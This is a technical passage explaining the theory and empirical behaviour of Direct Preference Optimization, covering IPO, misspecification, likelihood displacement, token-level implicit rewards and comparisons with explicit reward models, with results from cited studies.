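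The counterexamples show which policies the loss permits, but training won't necessarily reach them. Suppose each of the three responses has its own adjustable score and training starts from the reference policy. Training on comparisons of A and B then changes only those two scores, and the final probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.447, 0.447 and 0.105. C's probability hardly changes, and its implicit reward of 0.05 is not evidence of its quality.

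A language model uses the same weights to compute the probability of every response, so C moves according to how the network generalises. In a simulation by Song and colleagues where 100 responses shared 16 features and the data covered half of the responses, DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When they simulated 500 responses with no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones regardless of their quality. A response missing from the data is thus not always a problem, but its implicit reward is an extrapolation, as a reward model's score would be.

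### Judges who always agree

DPO may learn nothing from circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The implicit reward is then zero everywhere and the policy does not change, even though the judges have a clear preference in every pair. RLHF would have the same problem, since its reward model also uses Bradley-Terry.

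*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, which unanimous judgements cause. If every judge prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can predict this only with an infinite reward gap. Every increase in the gap lowers the DPO loss, so the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero. This happens whatever the value of β, because no finite penalty outweighs an infinite reward. The reference policy's restraint also weakens gradually as preferences become more certain.

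This can happen even if some judges would disagree. If 80% of judges would prefer a response, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it about half the time, and the data will then show a preference of 100%. When each pair has only one judgement, as in some public datasets discussed in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), every recorded preference must be 100%.

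A separate reward model trained on the same data would also need infinite scores to fit it perfectly. But developers regularise reward models, so the actual scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection by skipping the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn competitor. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an infinite gap. The resulting loss needs the same data as DPO:

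$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO always rewards a larger gap between winner and loser, but IPO has a target. Multiplying the expression inside the square by β shows that the target is an implicit reward gap of 0.5, and the loss rises again if the gap goes beyond it. When judges disagree, opposing judgements of the same pair pull the gap below 0.5. For a dataset with a single pair of responses, the optimal gaps are:

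| Judges who prefer the first response | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.499 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

Mistaking an 80% preference for a unanimous one raises the gap from 0.30 to 0.50 under IPO and from 1.39 to infinity under DPO. In practice, a DPO run stops while the gap is still finite, so the final gap depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on β.

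In an experiment by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's results got worse with more passes over the training data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss, whose penalty grows as a response's probability falls, the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout. They used a very small β of 0.01, which makes overfitting more likely.

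IPO does not solve the problem of missing responses. Its loss contains the same log-ratios as DPO's, so all the policies in the table with A, B and C also have the same IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but leaves each one's own probability free. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but they assume that the dataset draws on every response the reference policy can produce. IPO's reward for a response also depends on the responses it is compared with, because adding many weak responses to the dataset changes how often each response wins. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula in which the optimal policy depends explicitly on how the pairs were sampled.

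### A network that cannot represent the best policy

*Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) calls the unrestricted policy of the derivation "tabular", meaning that one could adjust the probability of any response to any prompt without affecting the others. In a real network, changing one weight changes many probabilities at once. Hu and colleagues add that stopping training early or penalising large weights also restricts the policy, so the link between reward and best policy no longer strictly holds.

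Gopalan's talk presents a geometric result from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards of all the policies the model can represent form a surface in that space. The surface has at most as many dimensions as the model has weights, which is far fewer than the space has. The true reward usually lies off the surface, even after shifting it by a constant for each prompt. In that case DPO is misspecified, which means that no setting of the model's weights matches the process that generated the data.

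DPO then finds the point on the surface that is closest to the true reward, where distance means

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^{*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big)$$

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, p* is the true probability that a judge prefers the first, and p<sub>θ</sub> is the same probability computed from the implicit reward. If the true reward is on the surface, the distance can reach zero whatever the counts are. Otherwise, the model has to fit some pairs badly, and the counts determine which ones.

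The paper's example has three responses, here called F, G and H, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single weight θ, and it writes the three responses with probabilities proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>, e<sup>−θ</sup> and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Any increase in F therefore comes with a decrease in G, although G is the best response. At β = 1, the result depends on which pair makes up nearly all of the data:

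| Most common pair | θ | Probabilities of F, G, H | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| F and H | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| F and G | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |

When most comparisons are between F and H, DPO correctly learns that F is better than H. But this model can fit that preference only by raising θ, which makes the best response the rarest and leaves the policy worse than before training, even though every judgement in the data was correct. Poor coverage is not the cause, because the example assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO, but their proof assumes that the implicit reward fits the true one closely on the covered responses, which is impossible for a misspecified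 model.

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't reduce the average reward, even for this one-weight policy. The unchanged reference policy is always available and has no penalty, so any policy that scores higher on average reward minus penalty must have at least as high an average reward. But the reward model may not be accurate, because it also has a limited number of weights and trains on the same uneven data.

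The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without restrictions, they could absorb all of it and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty confines them to changes in reward that would not alter the best RLHF policy. In the example, the permitted changes shift F and G equally. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can approximately express with θ = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the adjustable numbers absorb. Training therefore favours G whichever pair is most common.

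The same paper tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After training on general preference data, DPO raised the score from 25.4% to 27.1% and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. After training on questions from the exam itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO scored 52.0%. AuxDPO's extra adjustable numbers for every training response could also have reduced overfitting, so these gains don't establish that misspecification held DPO back. The theory behind AuxDPO is an approximation for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference policy, but developers usually choose a small β. Nobody has measured how far the true reward lies from the surface for a model with billions of weights.

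### Why preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, since the lost probability must move to other responses. The loss can still improve, because it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and the gap widens if the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses declined steadily during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred responses lose probability on test data as well as on training data.

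Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that this decline is to be expected. They average the implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

This average starts at zero and is below zero once the policy differs from the reference policy, because a KL divergence is never negative. In the running example, it is −0.12 for the best policy, because the common response A became less likely while the rarer B and C became more likely.

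The identity is correct, but it concerns the reference policy's typical responses, not the preferred ones. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and close it by noting that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. If the reference policy then produces responses with the same distribution as the preferred ones, the average covers the preferred responses too. In their experiment, the implicit reward of preferred responses fell when fine-tuning came first and stayed above zero when it did not.

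Song and colleagues object that the pairs more often come from the reference policy, so its responses include losers as well as winners. In the example, if the dataset consists of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, the winners have an average implicit reward of 0.21 under the best policy and the losers −0.15. The best policy therefore does not require winners to lose probability. The identity would also hold for a policy with scrambled weights, so it cannot explain where the lost probability goes.

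Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found displacement in a much simpler setting. They trained models with single-token responses to one prompt, a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement also occurred under IPO and in models without prior fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the preferred responses isn't necessary for the decline, though it may contribute.

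Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, or list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. To score a token, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which gives their inner product. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, and that one entry records how negative a word is, with −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never". If the words' other entries are identical, the winner minus the loser is −1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere. Adding this difference to the text's vector changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the training intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

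The preferred response is therefore more likely to lose probability when it is similar to the rejected one, because subtracting one from the other removes what they share. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. They trained on subsets of 512 pairs, chosen to differ in similarity score. The more similar the pairs were, the more probability the preferred responses lost, while in the least similar pairs they gained probability. An earlier proposed measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the decline.

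*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Ren and Sutherland trace this effect to the push against rejected responses, which dominates DPO's gradient. Pipano and colleagues found that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

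Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". It is useful if the probability moves to better ones, as in Song and colleagues' simulation with shared features. It is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to findings that DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

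Razin and colleagues found a serious case in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as preferable, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so the two responses in most pairs were very similar. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of preferred responses, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked better and raised the refusal rate above its starting level.

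The DPO loss fell during the failed run, which means the implicit reward got better at separating the preferred responses from the rejected ones in the preference pairs. Over the same run, the policy that defined this reward complied with unsafe requests more often.

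## The implicit reward token by token

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action, but a language model writes one token at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again with each token as a separate action. The loss is the same, but each token now has its own implicit reward, which includes the token's effect on the rest of the response.

### The soft Bellman equation

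Let the state s<sub>t</sub> be the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response, and let y<sub>t</sub> be the next token. Appending y<sub>t</sub> gives the next state, s<sub>t+1</sub>. Suppose each token has a reward r(s<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), and the reward of a response is the sum over its tokens. A single reward for the complete response is the special case in which only the last token's reward can be nonzero. The KL penalty also splits into one term per token.

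One can find the best policy by working backwards. Before the last token, the original derivation's formula for the best policy applies directly. The highest total of reward minus penalty from that state, β times the logarithm of the partition function, is the state's value, V*. One token earlier, each choice brings its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to. That sum is the Q-function, which takes the place of the reward in the same formula:

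$$Q^*(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,y)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,e^{(Q^*(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions where this one has the logarithm of a sum, and the two agree as β approaches zero. Taking the logarithm of the third line and substituting the first gives

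$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The log-ratio of a token is therefore its immediate reward plus the change in value it causes. This is the token's advantage, Q* minus V*. Its average over the policy's own choices is β times the KL divergence at that state, rather than zero as for an ordinary advantage, because V* already subtracts the penalty for the current token.

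Adding up the log-ratios over a response of T tokens cancels every value in between, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of the whole response. On the right, V*(s<sub>T</sub>) is zero because nothing follows the end of the response, and V*(s<sub>0</sub>) is β log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share this starting value, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving the DPO loss.

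The derivation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and to be complete. If judges compared unfinished responses by the reward earned so far, the values of the two stopping points would generally differ and so would not cancel. The current state and token must also fully determine the next state. This holds while the model is writing, but a random reply from a user or environment would leave an extra term in the sum. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) found the same in an independent version of the derivation in *DPO Meets PPO*.

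### A two-token example

Suppose that every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b, and that the reference policy gives both a probability of 0.5 at every step. The response "aa" has a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the other three have a reward of zero. With β = 1, the best policy writes "aa" with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. The probabilities and values for single tokens are:

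| Text so far | Next token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | a | 0 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| (none) | b | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.29 |
| a | a | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| a | b | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.20 |
| b | a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first "a" brings no reward itself, but its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.71 because the reward for "aa" is still possible after it. The value after the first "a" is 0.92 rather than 1.39, because the best policy still writes "b" a fifth of the time and incurs a penalty for favouring "a". The two log-ratios for "aa" add up to 0.83, which is the reward of 1.39 minus the starting value of 0.56.

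This is the strongest formal reason to think DPO can train a model to have foresight. Even if judges compare only finished responses and never rate the first token, the policy that best fits their choices will still select early tokens for what they lead to. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any reward on tokens, if the comparisons meet the conditions above.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reach a similar result from the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over complete responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, so a model that predicts one token at a time can look ahead, "provided that we can learn q appropriately", where q is the model's score for each token. Learning q is most of the difficulty. Computing token rewards from the scores takes a number of steps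 that grows linearly with the length of the response, but computing the scores from the rewards takes exponentially many, so training can only approximate the scores.

Even the exact optimum may look ahead only weakly. If responses have ten tokens and only ten a's in a row earn the ln 4, the best policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.501. The reference policy completes the sequence so rarely that the first token hardly affects the expected reward. Raising that probability to 0.71 again would take a reward of about 6.6. A smaller β would also raise it, and at DPO's default β of 0.1, a reward of ln 4 brings it to 0.9995. How much the best policy looks ahead depends on the size of the reward relative to β and on how often the reference policy already reaches the outcome.

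### Which token earned the reward

Finished comparisons cannot show where in a response the reward was earned. Rafailov and colleagues express this with potential-based shaping, an idea from a reinforcement learning paper of 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is zero at the end of a response, and define a new reward:

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

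The added terms cancel along the response, as the values did, so every response to a prompt gains the same constant, −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). Predicted preferences and the best policy therefore stay the same. In the example, the original reward gives 0 and 1.39 to the two tokens of "aa". If Φ is 1 after a first "a" and zero elsewhere, these rewards become 1 and 0.39, and the second token of "ab" now gets −1. Setting Φ to V* turns the rewards for "aa" into the log-ratios, 0.36 and 0.47. This result extends the earlier equivalence between rewards that differ by a function of the prompt.

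With the log-ratio version as the reward, every state has a value of zero, because this version already includes every change in value. A policy that maximises only the next token's implicit reward, minus the penalty, is therefore optimal for the whole response. The trained model needs no separate process that simulates later tokens and compares outcomes, since the token probabilities already contain the result of such a comparison.

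The paper's title comes from a related result, a bijection (a one-to-one correspondence) between token rewards and Q-functions. Working backwards from the end of the response gives the Q-function for any reward, and subtracting the next state's value from Q recovers the reward. Two different rewards cannot share a Q-function. At the last token where they differ, all later rewards agree, so the next state has the same value under both, and the Q-values differ by exactly the difference in reward. The argument works because text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state.

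Rafailov and colleagues define their Q-function to include β log π<sub>ref</sub>, so the scores a network computes for each token before turning them into probabilities can serve as Q-values. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is the token-level form of the earlier point that every policy has an implicit reward.

### What finite training achieves

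All of these results describe the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues are more careful about training, writing in the 2024 paper that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward". Reinforcement learning improves a policy against a fixed reward, whereas DPO changes the implicit reward, and the policy is always already optimal for that reward. They therefore do not claim that the implied values should rise during training. They add that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

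A small dataset shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that judges in the two-token example compare only "aa" with "bb", and choose "aa" 80% of the time. All four policies below fit these choices exactly, to within rounding:

| Policy | First token a | a after a | a after b | Log-ratios of "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36, 0.47 |
| All credit to the first token | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47, 0 |
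| No credit to the first token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0, 0.47 |
| Trained from the reference policy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.36, 0.18 |

The second policy writes the worthless "ab" as often as "aa", and the third has no preference about the first token. The last row shows the result of DPO training in small steps when every token in every context has its own adjustable score. The first token ends up at 0.71 again, by coincidence. Training raised the scores of both tokens in the winner and lowered the scores of both tokens in the loser, whether or not each one mattered, so the model now favours "a" after "b" for no benefit. Comparisons that link all four responses would leave only the best policy. For responses of hundreds of tokens, no dataset comes close to linking all possible responses, so credit assignment depends on how the network generalises from overlapping examples.

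*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy and a value function are optimal if they satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every state and for every token. DPO enforces only the sum of these equations from the prompt to the end of the response, and the paper lists "no credit assignment" among its drawbacks. This criticism is accurate for a single preference pair but too strong in general, because many overlapping comparisons can still determine the credit for each token.

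Their alternative, OREO, trains a separate value network with the policy and penalises violations of the equation from every position in the response. It learns from individual solutions marked right or wrong, so it needs no pairs. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with OREO solved 77.3% of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and 52.5% of MATH (competition problems), compared with 74.4% and 49.2% after DPO. The two methods differ in several ways, any of which could have contributed to these results. In a more direct test, OREO was changed to enforce the policy's equation only from the prompt, as DPO does, and accuracy fell on both benchmarks. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) also moves from whole responses to steps, by using the policy network as the Q-function and fitting it together with a value function.

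Wang and colleagues also compared the value network with the value implied by the policy's log-ratios. In one GSM8K solution, the incorrect step "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80" lowered the value network's estimate from 0.816 to 0.385. The estimate from the log-ratios also fell, but by much less. In a harder problem from MATH, only the value network favoured the correct next step. The two estimates would agree if the soft Bellman equation held everywhere. They may differ because the policy scores all next tokens from a single internal vector, whereas the value network processes the text after the step is complete. However, these are individual cases, and the policy was trained with OREO, not DPO.

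### Looking for credit in trained models

In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They inserted errors into correct summaries and computed the implicit reward of every token. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The altered summary gave the offer as $250,000 and called the entry-level job a management position. The token rewards differed between the two versions at both errors and were similar elsewhere. Token rewards also revealed an invented "busted knee" in a summary about a runner and an invented "iPhone" in one about cameras.

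The judges who labelled the training data compared whole summaries, so the model must have learned which parts were wrong from those comparisons or from what it already knew. Rafailov and colleagues note that the first salary error did not distort the rewards of the tokens after it. They think this suggests that DPO might combine good parts of different examples, but they describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. The examples provide little evidence about foresight, because each marked token is itself an error. A test of foresight would need a token that looks harmless when the model writes it but leads to a mistake later.

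Other examples look less favourable. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which DPO gives nearly uniform rewards to all tokens, although it gives lower rewards to several wrong ones. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a GSM8K problem where line breaks receive large rewards in both the correct and the incorrect solution, while important numbers receive little.

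A low reward for a correct number can be appropriate. If the reference policy already gives the number a probability of 0.95, training can raise that probability by a factor of at most about 1.05, so the number's implicit reward cannot exceed about 0.05β. Its advantage should also be small, because a correct number that was almost certain to appear barely changes the expected outcome. However, the incorrect "$135" in the same example should have received a clearly negative reward and did not.

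Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) report in *Se-DPO* that such noise is typical of early training. In the DPO run they tracked, the tokens with the largest rewards kept changing, and the early and final sets had limited overlap. The ranking gradually approached that of the final checkpoint. This does not establish that the final rewards are accurate, because any run would show some of this trend, since its last checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself. The paper also reports that when the reference policy was less certain of the next token, that token's reward varied more between checkpoints (a rank correlation of 0.86). This fits one of Chen and colleagues' explanations for the noise, that dividing by the reference probability adds uncertainty.

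Se-DPO weights each token in the loss according to the current size of its reward and the reference policy's uncertainty. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. A version with fixed weights reached only 41.2%. But the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

### Searching with the policy's own probabilities

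If token probabilities contain information about future reward, a search for probable text should also find text with a high reward. A program can search for the best next few tokens by scoring each candidate sequence as the sum of its rewards, β times its reference log-probability, and the value of the state it reaches. Substituting the advantage formula cancels the values again and leaves β times the sequence's log-probability under the best policy, plus a constant. The program can therefore use the policy to search and does not need a separate value function.

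This search counts the reference probability as well as the reward, so in the earlier example with responses A, B and C it would return A or B and never C, even though C has the highest reward.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. They used DPO models trained with three values of β on 256 test posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary to the one people preferred. Keeping five partial responses instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

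They interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search finds text that the learned reward overrates. If so, which is plausible, the implicit reward becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, much as a separate reward model does. But the reported results cover only DPO models. Beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so the gain at five beams may not come from DPO having learned values for partial responses.

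### Training another policy on the token rewards

A more demanding use of token rewards is to train a new policy on them. In ordinary PPO, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. Zhong and colleagues' Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's log-ratios as rewards for individual tokens. A small reward model adds a score at the end, which helps prevent very long or very short responses.

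Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, they measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length. DPO reached 17.4%, PPO 19.5% and RTO 27.0%. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. They then varied where the rewards arrived:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| RTO, reward at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
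| Same total, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| Same total, paid at the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Token rewards, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The last row is the most informative. Subtracting the sum of the log-ratios at the final token leaves only the small reward model's score in the total, so DPO no longer affects which complete responses score highest. The result is still nearly as good as RTO's. This is exactly potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to the sum of the log-ratios so far. In theory, the best policy does not change, but PPO gets earlier information about which tokens are promising. DPO's token rewards evidently contain some of that information, at least for chat responses.

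They helped less on mathematics. Chen and colleagues argue that a network that must also generate text is a poor source of token rewards, because a model can be confident and wrong. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) is a separate network trained on the same kind of preference pairs, and its score for each token serves as a Q-value. The derivation assumes that an optimal policy is almost deterministic and replaces a term that varies between pairs with a constant, so the scores only approximate true Q-values.

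They used different reward models with 70 billion parameters to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, and averaged its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH with one attempt per problem. REINFORCE, the second algorithm, is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than PPO:

| Source of the reward | With PPO | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO log-ratio per token | 48.0% | 47.6% |
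| Q-RM score per token | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Training the small policy directly with DPO gave 49.0%, so taking token rewards from a much larger DPO model brought no benefit over ordinary DPO. Unlike RTO, this test did not add a separate reward model's score at the end, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each reward model gave a complete, correct GSM8K solution a higher total reward than a complete, incorrect one. DPO's implicit reward was more accurate than Q-RM on this test, yet the policies trained with Q-RM solved more problems. A reward can rank complete responses well while assigning credit to their tokens badly, as happened with two of the policies fitted to "aa" and "bb".

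## Implicit reward and explicit reward model compared

A DPO model and an explicit reward model can start from the same network, train on the same comparisons and minimise the same loss. They differ only in how they compute a response's score. The explicit model reads the whole response and converts the network's final internal vector into a number, while the implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. This difference affects how well they rank unseen responses. It is less clear whether it also explains why PPO often produces better policies than DPO.

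### Ranking unseen responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the preferred response got the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%. The chat data came from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged responses to general prompts. Each figure is an average over the six models:

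| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

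After training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points less accurate than the explicit model on new chat pairs but ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this reversal open. The gap was largest when the models were trained on mathematics and tested on problems from another benchmark. The explicit model stayed almost perfect there, while the implicit reward fell close to chance. In the last row, both are close to chance, so that result gives little reason to prefer either.

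An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the training dataset, nearly an even split, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. Across all the tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the explicit model on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the source of the responses changed.

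The two studies have different results on new pairs from the training dataset, although both used UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes through the data and the explicit model for one, using settings they had tuned on UltraFeedback. The size of the gap may therefore depend on tuning.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) added an intermediate reward, equal to the policy's log-probability without any reference policy. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the explicit reward model was the most accurate, the intermediate reward came second and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries. Razin and colleagues also removed the reference policy, but this did not close the gap, so the reference policy can be at most part of the cause.

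### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of a different, unseen response. To keep the mathematics simple, they freeze the network and train only its last layer. For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\;=\;\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

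Here h is the network's internal vector after reading a prompt and response, η is the learning rate, g is the probability, under the current reward, that the judge prefers the loser, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Suppose that the winner is "Yes" with vector (1, 0), the loser is "No" with vector (−1, 0), and the network has similar vectors for words with similar meanings, say (0.9, 0.1) for "Sure" and (−0.9, 0.1) for "Nope". The winner minus the loser is (2, 0), so the explicit model's reward for "Sure" rises in proportion to 1.8 and its reward for "Nope" falls by as much, even though neither word appeared in its training data.

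The implicit reward does not transfer in this way. A token's probability depends on that token's own vector in the last layer, and training on "Yes" and "No" does not change the vectors of "Sure" and "Nope". Their probabilities may still change, because all probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor. The two words therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on this pair stays at 50% however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this for any pair of unseen single-token responses when the network is frozen.

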